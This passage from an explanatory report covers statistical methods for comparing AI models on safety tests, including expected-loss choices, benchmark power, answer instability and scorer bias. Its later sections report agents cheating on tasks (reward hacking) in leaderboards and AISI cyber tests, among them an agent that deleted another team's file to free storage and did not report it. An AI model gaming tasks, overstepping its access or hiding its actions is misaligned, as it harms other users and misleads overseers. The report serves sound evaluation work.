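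The method also adds a margin to extend its result from the pool to all similar requests. With N cases in the pool, scores between 0 and 1, and α₂ as the part of the error level reserved for this step, the margin is

√(ln(2/α₂) / 2N)

For a pool of 400 cases and α₂ = 2.5%, that is 7.4 percentage points, more than the whole limit on harmful compliance. Reducing it to one point takes a pool of about 22,000 cases. *CELEUS* is therefore useful to an evaluator with plenty of test cases but few labels, and does little for a buyer with a small benchmark.

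Zhou and colleagues let an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results, as a red team does. The auditor looks for a weak spot, which they define as a group making up at least 5% of cases on which the system performs below a stated standard. They made a science question-answering system worse at chemistry, then measured how many cases it took to establish the fault. An auditor who already knew where the fault was could do it with 15 to 25 cases.

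Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed the fault and passed the damaged system. Their conclusion was statistically valid because they claimed only that this particular audit would not find a weak spot. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the whole system to be sound only in the limit of a very long audit, and only if the auditor would eventually find any weak spot that exists. A quick audit is therefore a good way to reject candidates before a full test, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

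### When real use differs from the test

All the release guarantees in this section assume that future requests resemble the test cases. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, in the users or in the model used as the filter can invalidate a certificate. An e-process remains valid whenever testing stops, but it doesn't account for a change in the population afterward.

Attackers can also try again, and with enough attempts even a rare miss becomes likely. Jawad and colleagues tested this with up to 100 variations of each attack. Two prompts from conventional optimisers missed 80% of attacks after 40 and 100 attempts. The prompt from their second method, certified at a limit of 10%, missed no more than 7% after 100. The certificate didn't guarantee this result, because the certification test allowed only one attempt per attack. A developer who expects persistent attackers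 can instead treat each series of attempts as one test case, count it as a failure if any attempt succeeds, and set the limit on the rate of these failures.

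## Choosing by expected loss

A release gate can pass several models or none, but the buyer still has to run one of them or keep the current system. The case for choosing by expected loss starts from this forced choice. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. One arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, with a p-value of 0.6 for the difference. The statistician should take the first bus, because insisting on a significant difference gains nothing and tossing a coin would slightly raise the chance of missing the train. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, had made a similar case about health care technologies. On this view, uncertainty matters for deciding whether to collect more data, but the buyer can choose a system without a statistically significant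 difference.

### From test results to an expected loss

*Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) sets out the calculation for a company that has to launch a new policy or roll it back. For a choice among AI models, the steps are:

1. Choose a prior for each failure rate, which is a probability distribution describing what the buyer believes before the test.
2. Combine the prior with the test results to get the posterior, which describes what the buyer should believe afterwards.
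3. Set a cost per failure for each metric, and estimate how many requests of each kind the model will face.
4. Average each model's total cost over its posterior. This average is the expected loss.
5. Choose the model with the lowest expected loss.

The beta distribution makes the second step easy. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the test has x failures in n independent cases, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and its mean is

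(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b extra test cases, of which a are failures. Under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate is equally likely, and the posterior mean for harmful compliance is 9/402, or 2.2%, for A and 3.2% for B.

Suppose the chosen model will receive 100,000 requests of each kind over its working life, and that each successful prompt injection and each false refusal costs $10. The expected losses then depend on the cost of a harmful compliance.

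| Cost of a harmful compliance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $221,000 | $192,000 | $281,000 |
| $60 | $289,000 | $289,000 | $393,000 |
| $100 | $378,000 | $418,000 | $542,000 |

As with index weights, the buyer should choose B unless a harmful compliance causes more than six times the loss of any other failure. But expected loss also depends on the number of requests of each kind, which an index of failure rates leaves out. If the service received 100 harmless requests for every one harmful request and one attempted injection, A would be the better choice only if a harmful compliance caused more than about 400 times the loss of any other failure.

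At $30, B's expected loss is $30,000 below A's, and the standard deviation of that difference is $42,000, so B has about a 76% chance of being cheaper. The difference is not statistically significant by any conventional test, but choosing A would mean choosing the system that is probably more expensive.

### When uncertainty changes the choice

The standard deviation of $42,000 did not affect the choice of B. When every failure costs the same amount, the expected loss is proportional to the posterior mean failure rate. A wider posterior with the same mean gives the same expected loss, because the higher and lower possible losses balance out in the average.

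Uncertainty about the rate of harmful compliance affects expected loss when costs jump at some threshold. Suppose a regulator would close the service, at a cost of $2 million, if the true rate were above 5%. The posterior probability that the rate is above 5% is 0.2% for A, 3.5% for B and 9.7% for C. The risk of closure adds about $3,000 to A's expected loss and $69,000 to B's. If each harmful compliance costs $30, this makes A the better choice, as would any closure cost above about $900,000. A model with B's posterior means but ten times as many test cases would have almost no chance of being above 5%, so under this cost structure more testing can make a model more attractive without changing its estimated rate.

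### What more testing is worth

A further test has value only if its result could change the choice. The upper limit is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the average saving if the buyer could learn every true rate before choosing:

EVPI = lowest expected loss now − average of the lowest loss once the true rates are known

If each harmful compliance costs $30, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) for choosing between A and B is about $5,900, so no test of the two could be worth more than that. This estimate leaves out C, which is unlikely to be the cheapest.

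*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the most a buyer could gain from learning the true value of one quantity alone. A buyer can use it to choose which metric to test. In the example, it is about $3,700 for harmful compliance, $380 for false refusals and $170 for prompt injection. It is much higher for harmful compliance because an error in that rate costs three times as much as the same error in either of the other rates.

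The expected value of sample information applies to a test of a particular size. If each response costs $1 to generate and score, and both models face the same number of new harmful requests, the approximate values are:

| New harmful requests per model | Value of the test | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| 600 | $1,800 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 1,600 | $2,700 | $3,200 | −$500 |

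The conventional power calculation called for about 3,800 cases to separate true rates of 2% and 3%. Testing both models on that many cases would cost $7,600, more than perfect information is worth here. But information is worth more to a service that handles more requests. One that expected 10 million requests of each kind could gain up to $590,000 from it, and the larger test would cost little by comparison.

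Some evaluations have little value because nobody can act on them in time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which findings arrived every two weeks, but developers changed the production system only three times in five months. The record doesn't show whether engineers were short of time or bundled their changes, but either way, faster testing alone would have made little difference.

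An evaluator can also choose individual test items this way. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own beta posterior and, at each step, runs the prompt expected to reduce overall uncertainty most. This cut the number of runs by 43% to 44% on two agent benchmarks. It saved little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because GPT-4o-mini, the model tested, showed the same refusal behaviour on nearly all of them. The method also aims to reduce uncertainty in the score, which is not always the uncertainty that could change a buyer's choice.

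### Pulling extreme scores towards the group

The calculation so far treats each model separately. A hierarchical model instead assumes that the true rates of several AI models come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all of them. It then moves each model's estimate towards the group average μ:

new estimate = μ + k × (observed rate − μ), where k = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_y²)

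Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the true rates across models and σ_y is the standard error of one observed rate. This adjustment, called shrinkage or partial pooling, is strong when the models differ little or the test is small, and weak when the real differences are much larger than the noise.

In the example, k is roughly 0.7 for false refusals and 0.4 for prompt injection. B's estimated rate of false refusals rises from 5.0% to 5.8%, and C's falls from 9.5% to 9.0%. On harmful compliance, the three observed rates differ no more than sampling noise would produce, so a simple estimate of σ_θ is zero and all three models get the same rate of 2.8%. This removes A's only advantage, so B has the lower expected loss at any cost ratio.

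That is too strong a conclusion to draw from three models. A full Bayesian analysis would allow the true rates to differ. If their standard deviation were half a point, A's one-point lead would shrink to about 0.3 points, and the cost ratio at which A becomes the better choice would rise from six to about 14. The answer depends heavily on this standard deviation, which is barely possible to estimate from three models.

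The UK AI Security Institute's software for this kind of analysis can pool results across models, benchmarks, subjects and repeated runs. It uses the same family of models as the hierarchical model in NIST AI 800-3. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *HiBayES*, particularly for agent tests, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and an evaluator may have fewer than 20 results. One of their examples uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with ten runs per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every run or failed every run. The analysis fitted these results better when it gave each task its own success probability. Safety failures may also cluster by task, which would make the simple beta posterior above too narrow.

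HiBayES also has a rule for declaring two models equivalent, which is risky for safety decisions. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one's 95% interval lies wholly inside the other's. But a very small test produces a very wide interval. With a flat prior, a model that failed one of 40 harmful requests would have an interval reaching 11%, and A's interval would lie inside it. The two models would then count as equivalent because one of them had hardly been tested.

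### Shrinkage instead of corrections

Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections leave the estimates alone and demand stronger evidence for each difference. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, published in a journal in 2012, argue that a hierarchical model largely makes such corrections unnecessary. Corrections guard against declaring a difference when the true difference is exactly zero, which they consider almost never the case in social research. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or greatly overstating its size, and shrinkage reduces both errors. It moves two estimates together faster than it reduces the uncertainty about them, so it multiplies the number of standard errors between them by

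1 / √(1 + σ_y²/σ_θ²)

In the example, this factor is about 0.84 for false refusals. The gap between B and C, the clearest of the nine, falls from 2.5 standard errors to 2.1. That is still above the usual threshold of 1.96 but below the 2.8 that Bonferroni's correction would require.

Gelman and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data based on an exam coaching experiment in eight schools. When true effects varied little between schools, uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right direction. On mathematics scores for US states, which do differ, the model supported more confident comparisons than a correction for the false discovery rate.

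The argument requires the groups to be exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason beforehand to expect one to score higher than another. If there is such a reason, the model has to include it. Exchangeability is plausible for three similar AI models on one metric, but much less so across harmful compliance, prompt injection and false refusals. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes from very different areas take more work to model. There also have to be enough groups to estimate how much they vary.

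The pooling must also apply to the quantities being compared. *Generics in science communication* (2026) cites the argument as a reason not to correct its tests for multiple comparisons, because its statistical model pools participants and test items. But that pooling would not by itself shrink the differences between the study's groups of people and language models. Even a well-built hierarchical model doesn't guarantee a 5% family-wise error rate, so it can't replace a correction that a regulator or contract requires.

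### Choosing without a prior

Charles Manski, an economist who studies how doctors should use trial results, accepts that a choice should minimise harm but doubts that people can often justify a prior. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, recommends minimax regret instead. Regret is the extra loss from failing to pick the best option. For a choice between two models, the average regret of a decision rule is

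regret = probability of choosing the worse model × difference in loss between the models

For each rule, the decision-maker calculates the expected regret under every combination of true rates considered possible and finds the largest value. The decision-maker then chooses the rule for which this largest value is smallest. Expected regret is low when the models are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one does little extra harm, and when they are far apart, because choosing the worse one is unlikely.

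In common settings, choosing the option with the best average result in the trial comes close to minimising the maximum regret. Manski calls this the empirical success rule. At $30 per harmful compliance, this means choosing B. If the difference in loss between A and B has a standard error of $42,000, the rule's greatest average regret is about $7,000, reached when the true difference is about $31,000.

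Suppose instead that A is already in use, and the buyer will switch to B only if B is significantly better at the 5% level. The greatest average regret is then about $43,000, six times as much, because the buyer would often keep A when B was clearly better. Manski objects that significance tests allow a 5% chance of one kind of error and a 10% to 20% chance of the other with no justification for the difference, and that they don't account for the size of the loss from each error.

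The same reasoning leads to smaller trials. Manski and Tetenov re-examined a melanoma trial that compared lymph node surgery with observation. The investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-percentage-point difference in survival, which corresponds to a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Keeping regret below that level would have required 488 patients, but the trial enrolled 1,939.

Minimax regret does not require a prior, but the buyer still has to set costs and decide which true rates are possible. If the buyer thought any rate from 0% to 100% was possible, the greatest regret in the example would be about $20,000 instead of $7,000, because rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate.

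### Objections

People disagree about how bad each outcome is, and the best choice can depend on this. *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI* calculates how common benefit has to be before a clinical AI tool should be used for everyone. The threshold is 80% if a benefit counts for a quarter as much as a harm, and 20% if it counts for four times as much. Buyers often need only a range, though. Two managers who put the loss ratio in the three-model example at 10 and at 50 would both choose A under the flat priors and equal numbers of requests used above. It is harder to decide whose losses count. A developer that adds up only its own losses will leave out most of the harm to people who never use its product, and no statistical method will reveal the omission.

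A developer can also choose a convenient prior. Suppose C's developer argues that an earlier version justifies a prior of Beta(20, 1980), equivalent to 20 failures in 2,000 cases. C's estimated rate of harmful compliance then falls from 3.7% to 1.4%, below A's, although C had the most failures in the test. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least stated openly, so others can criticise it. If it is expressed as a number of cases, a buyer can ask to see the 2,000 earlier results and check whether the two versions are similar enough. A buyer can also give every candidate the same prior and see whether the choice changes under a more pessimistic one.

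The main safety objection to an expected-loss rule is that it can lead a developer to release a model that nobody has shown to be safe, because it selects the best available option even if every option is bad. In the example, at $100 per harmful compliance, the rule selects A, although 400 cases were too few to show that A meets the 8% limit on prompt injection. Part of the reply is that the options should include keeping the current system or deploying nothing, each with its own expected loss. A developer rarely has to release a new model, whereas the statistician has to take a bus. Manski allows that putting the burden of proof on a new treatment might be reasonable when the existing one is known to work well.

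Another reply is to include waiting among the options. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a drug has enough evidence for approval when further research would lose patients at least as much health through delay as it would save by preventing a wrong decision. In the paper's example, a new treatment has an expected cure rate of 65%, against 55% for standard care, but a further trial would still be worthwhile because it would save 436 years of good health and lose 127. The 127 years include only health lost during the two-year delay. If patients who missed the treatment could never have it later, the loss would be nearer 800 years and, under the same rule, immediate approval would be better. A value-of-information rule can therefore require more evidence than a simple comparison of averages, but whether it does depends on assumptions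 that are easy to overlook.

It is safer to use a risk gate as well as expected loss. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, requires a proposed use of AI to pass a risk gate regardless of its projected value, and adds a limit on expected loss where an organisation's policy calls for one. In an invented example, an AI system handles 300 cases a day in a pilot, 1% of its actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. The expected loss is $219,000 a year, which is within the $300,000 limit even with no safeguards. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, it would be $1.2 million. To stay within the limit, safeguards would have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions, but the planned human review would stop only 31%. Srivastava gives untested safeguards no credit, and credits tested ones with the lower confidence bound on the share of unsafe actions they catch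 in live tests.

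## How much sampling noise weakens published safety comparisons

Buyers who rely on a leaderboard or a developer's report, rather than running their own tests, can't choose the sample size, and it is often too small to compare models reliably. If two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of harmful requests, a typical safety suite will usually be too small to detect the difference. The same suite can be large enough when failures are common, or when one model fails many times as often as another.

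### Eight suites and a halved failure rate

In July 2026, Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used suites to detect that one model fails half as often as another. The table below gives the results for four of them, with true failure rates of 1% and 0.5% and a 5% significance level. The last column shows the expected number of failures for each model.

| Suite | Prompts | Power | Expected failures |
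|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 2.5 and 1.3 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 4 and 2 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 5.2 and 2.6 |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 21 and 10.5 |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model in a one-sided test or about 4,700 in a two-sided one. The buyer in the three-model example has 400 cases per metric, as many as HarmBench. At that sample size, the expected number of failures is four for one model and two for the other, and chance can easily hide that difference.

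Chance can also reverse the order of the two models. In a test of 400 prompts, the less safe of these two models would have fewer failures about 15% of the time, and the two would tie about 12% of the time. The published order would still be right almost three-quarters of the time.

When such a small test finds a significant difference, it overstates the size of that difference. With 400 prompts, the observed gap has to be about one percentage point to reach significance, but the true gap is half a point. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore make the gap look at least about twice as large as it is.

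The comparison takes far fewer prompts when failures are more frequent. At failure rates of 8% and 4%, about 430 prompts give 80% power. Half of the suites are large enough, and HarmBench is slightly too small. Larger differences between models also help. If the safer model fails 1% of the time, 400 prompts give 80% power once the other model's failure rate reaches about 3.6%.

Kaur assumed these failure rates instead of measuring them, so the audit reflects only the suites' sizes, not their quality. The suites also measure different things. AdvBench and HarmBench consist of harmful requests, XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test for false refusals, and SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about safety.

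The power figures assume that the two models' results are independent of each other and that the prompts are too. Pairing the models' results on each prompt could roughly halve the number of prompts needed, but similarity among prompts would increase it. For example, if AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts. Readers can't tell which effect is larger without the results for each prompt.

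### Certifying one model takes less data

Kaur points out that a suite too small to compare two models can still be large enough to show that one model's failure rate is below a limit. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to support a limit of 1% when a model has no failures. For a model with no failures on AdvBench, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. None of the suites is large enough to support a limit of 0.1%, and a model whose true rate was exactly 0.1% would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time.

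Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose the question is whether a model fails at rate p or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio for a test of n prompts with no failures is

LR(no failures) = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test with no failures if the true failure rate is p, divided by the probability if the rate is p/2. For 520 prompts and p = 1%, the ratio is 0.073, so a clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. For p = 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.3, because a clean test is likely at either rate.

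The factor the decision-maker needs depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Someone who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a factor of 100. A test with no failures reaches that factor after 915 prompts if p is 1%, and after about 9,200 if p is 0.1%.

However, a test that allows no failures is hard to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, the lower of the two rates, would get through 915 prompts without a failure only about 1% of the time.

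### A clean test against one observed failure

A single failure in n prompts has its own likelihood ratio, which is

LR(one failure) = 2 × ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ⁻¹

The factor of 2 arises because a failure on any one prompt is twice as likely at rate p as at rate p/2. Kaur compared the two ratios and found that a clean test is stronger evidence than one failure when p is above roughly 0.69/n, the rate at which the less safe model would average 0.69 failures in the test. This threshold is 0.13% for AdvBench and 0.17% for a test of 400 prompts.

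If the higher failure rate, p, is 1%, a run of AdvBench's 520 prompts with no failures gives 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a run with one failure. Both results favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five failures on average. A single failure favours the higher rate only if p is below about 0.27%.

The result is more useful for rare and grave harms. If p is 0.001%, a clean AdvBench run is almost no evidence, while one failure nearly doubles the odds that the model has the higher rate. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no clean test can rule out. So a buyer should give more weight to one confirmed case of a model giving weapons instructions than to a clean run on a benchmark of ordinary size.

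A better test can also provide more evidence without more prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attack campaign would then be as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark with p = 0.1%. If the team would break both kinds of model 90% of the time, a failed campaign would give no evidence about which kind it had attacked. Published attack success rates usually omit the rate for acceptable models. Kaur also warns that a campaign of 100 adaptive attempts counts as one trial, not 100, because each attempt builds on the last.

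### Different answers to the same prompt

Most of these calculations concern chance variation in which prompts are chosen, but a safety score can also change when the same prompts are repeated. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

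At temperature zero, the five responses to a prompt received different labels for 7.8% of prompts, averaged over the four models. At temperature 1.0, this flip rate was 19.4%. Rounding differences on the processors can change an answer even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness. Inconsistent labeling by the judge accounted for at least nine of the 81 flips in one model at temperature zero.

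Larsen compared single responses from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, with the verdict from repeated runs. They agreed 92.5% of the time across all temperatures, 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. Disagreement was most common where the harm is debatable. For 89% of the 112 prompts requesting copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses received the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable.

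A flip rate of 19.4% adds only a little noise to a leaderboard's refusal rates, because about 94% of the responses to a typical prompt had the same label at temperature 1.0, and flips towards refusal partly cancel flips towards compliance. Larsen's figures imply that if all 876 prompts were run repeatedly, a model's refusal rate would vary with a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 points. At the models' average refusal rate of 83%, the ordinary standard error is about 1.3 points, which already includes this noise.

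One response per prompt can therefore be enough to compare averages if the publisher gives the standard error, but it is not enough to support a claim about a particular prompt, such as a developer's claim to have fixed a known failure. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. All four models were small, so the flip rates may not apply to models at the top of current leaderboards.

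Repeating answers helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of items but none of the noise from the answers. Wang measured both kinds of noise on capability benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with 1,000 answers per problem, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. For two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one sixth, so averaging 36 answers per item would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter.

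Pairing and repeated answers can greatly reduce the gap needed for significance, even on a small benchmark. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that each solve about half the problems has to reach about 12 points to be significant with one answer per problem and no pairing. With pairing and enough repeated answers, two to four points can be enough. Refusal tests may gain less from repetition, since about 80% of Larsen's prompts kept the same label in all five responses even at temperature 1.0.

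Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have only the published scores. In most pairs of models, the paired standard error of the gap was close to the standard error of a single model's score:

SE(A − B, paired) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the three-model example, this gives a standard error of 0.8 points for harmful compliance, so A's one-point lead over B would be 1.3 standard errors. The pattern was regular enough that a leaderboard could print one approximate error bar per model, although this isn't valid for paired comparisons in general. However, Wang found the pattern on tests that score correct answers, and models' rare safety failures may overlap less than their mistakes in mathematics.

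### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

These methods apply to the scores in Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by their average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol has 1.1%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, states that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The 25 scenarios span 11 environments, and each model runs each variant of a scenario five times.

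Neither source gives the total number of runs, but it must exceed 125 (five per scenario). With 125 runs, five cases of cheating would be 4.0% and six would be 4.8%, so a rate of 4.1% would be impossible.

Faisal also gives an interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, but doesn't state its confidence level. The standard error is about 1.7 points if this is a 95% interval, roughly what 140 independent runs would give, or 2.0 points if it is a 90% interval. It is also unclear whether the interval accounts for similarity between runs of the same scenario.

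The table therefore expresses each gap as a multiple of its standard error, calculated in two ways. The first way counts each model's runs as 140 independent ones. The second counts them as only 25, on the assumption that all runs of a scenario have the same outcome. Both treat the two models' results as unrelated.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard errors, 140 cases | Standard errors, 25 cases |
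|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7 | 13.3 | 5.6 |

Only the last gap clearly exceeds sampling noise under both assumptions. Even if all outcomes within each environment were the same, leaving 11 independent cases, that gap would be about 3.7 standard errors. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is probably real, but that conclusion depends on how similar the runs of a scenario are. The improvement would also fail a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs of models, which requires about 3.65 standard errors.

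GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is uncertain under either assumption. Astra's entire score could come from one scenario in which it cheated in a fifth of its runs. The second assumption is too pessimistic for Astra, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, more than Astra's score. The normal approximation is also crude when so few scenarios produce any cheating. A paired analysis of scenario-level results would be a better basis for ranking the leading models.

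Some evidence suggests that cheating is concentrated in a few settings. A LessWrong post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports early results from an unfinished benchmark of the same kind. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average. Almost all of this cheating occurred in two environments, and the rate was near zero in most of the others. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's test. The ranking of models can evidently depend on which scenarios are tested.

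The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in tests of cyber skills. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs). The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

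If all five models had about 475 independent runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would be 3.1 standard errors, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be only 0.7. A design effect above about 2.5 would make even the largest gap non-significant. Ten runs per task with a correlation of 0.17 between them would produce a design effect that large.

Larger tests can measure low failure rates more precisely. In Gray Swan's November red-teaming contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Attempts by the same person are related, so they provide far less information than 5.7 million independent attempts would. But with thousands of attackers, sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a gap of 11 points.

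### What publishers report

Readers can make these calculations only if publishers report the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures for frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and cases for a harm rate. None gave the information needed to allow for related cases. Academic papers often leave out uncertainty too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that 16% used statistical tests.

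Exact counts can still be ambiguous. Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2%, for which Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses and the other prompts drew none, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that concerns users, because they receive individual responses.

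Meta's Llama 3 report gave each HumanEval score a 95% confidence interval of about seven points either side. The intervals treat each model separately. Without pairing, two models' scores have to differ by about ten points for the difference to be significant, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons fall short. Wang recommends stating whether an error bar covers the choice of test items, the randomness of the answers, or both, and whether it comes from a paired comparison.

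Kaur proposes a reporting template that would fill most of these gaps. For each kind of harm, a developer would state what counts as one trial, the numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, and how much related cases resemble each other. Developers already have the counts, so reporting them would take almost no extra work.

### Which comparisons to believe

Where a publisher gives counts, there is a quick check for two models tested on the same number of cases. If one has x failures and the other y, the difference is significant at about the 5% level when

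|x − y| > 2√(x + y)

The rule is only approximate for very small counts. It assumes independent cases and no pairing, and it is slightly too strict when failures are common. If the cases come in families, a cautious reader can count families with at least one failure instead of individual failures.

Suppose a developer announces that a new model fails half as often as its predecessor on a test of 400 prompts. If the failure rate fell from 2% to 1%, the failures fell from eight to four. That drop of four is well below the roughly seven required, so the announcement is weak evidence of progress. If the rate fell from 40% to 20%, the failures fell from 160 to 80. That drop of 80 is far above the required 31, so the same relative improvement is convincing.

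Published comparisons are therefore most trustworthy when failures are common and the gap is large, as between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the models that cheated least. Readers can usually trust a leaderboard's placement of models in the worst group, but the order of the leading models is much less certain, and a safety-conscious buyer is most likely to be choosing among those. With 400 cases and failure rates near 1%, the buyer should treat a twofold difference as a tie until a larger or paired test separates the models.

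## Whether benchmark design matters more than sampling noise

A larger or paired test can separate two closely matched models, but the result holds only for the prompts in the test and for what the scorer counts as a failure. Critics of safety benchmarks argue that these choices usually matter more than sample size. More test cases reduce sampling error, but they can't repair a test that asks the wrong questions or scores the answers badly. The two kinds of error combine like this:

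average squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

The bias is the gap between the rate that unlimited testing would give and the rate the buyer wants to know. Suppose model B in the three-model example complies with 4% of harmful requests, but the scorer misses a quarter of those failures. The measured rate will then be about 3%. With 400 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, which includes the true rate. With 40,000 cases, it narrows to between 2.8% and 3.2% and excludes the true rate.

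*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrated the effect with AI judges scoring matches from Chatbot Arena. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five wordings of their instructions. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78% of the time.

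The choice of prompts can cause the same problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. However, the queries came mostly from ordinary users, and a benchmark of attacks should look different from ordinary traffic. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

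### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured the influence of prompts and scorers separately. They took five benchmarks of harmful requests, all based on the usage policies of major AI providers, and applied every benchmark's scorer to the answers to every benchmark's prompts. They tested 13 open models, including three that other developers had altered to remove refusals. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers labelled the same answers, so chance variation in the answers can't explain why the scorers disagree.

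On the prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions, the five scorers gave very different results:

| Scorer | What counts as a failure | Share of answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Answering to any degree | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking policy | 29% |
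| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

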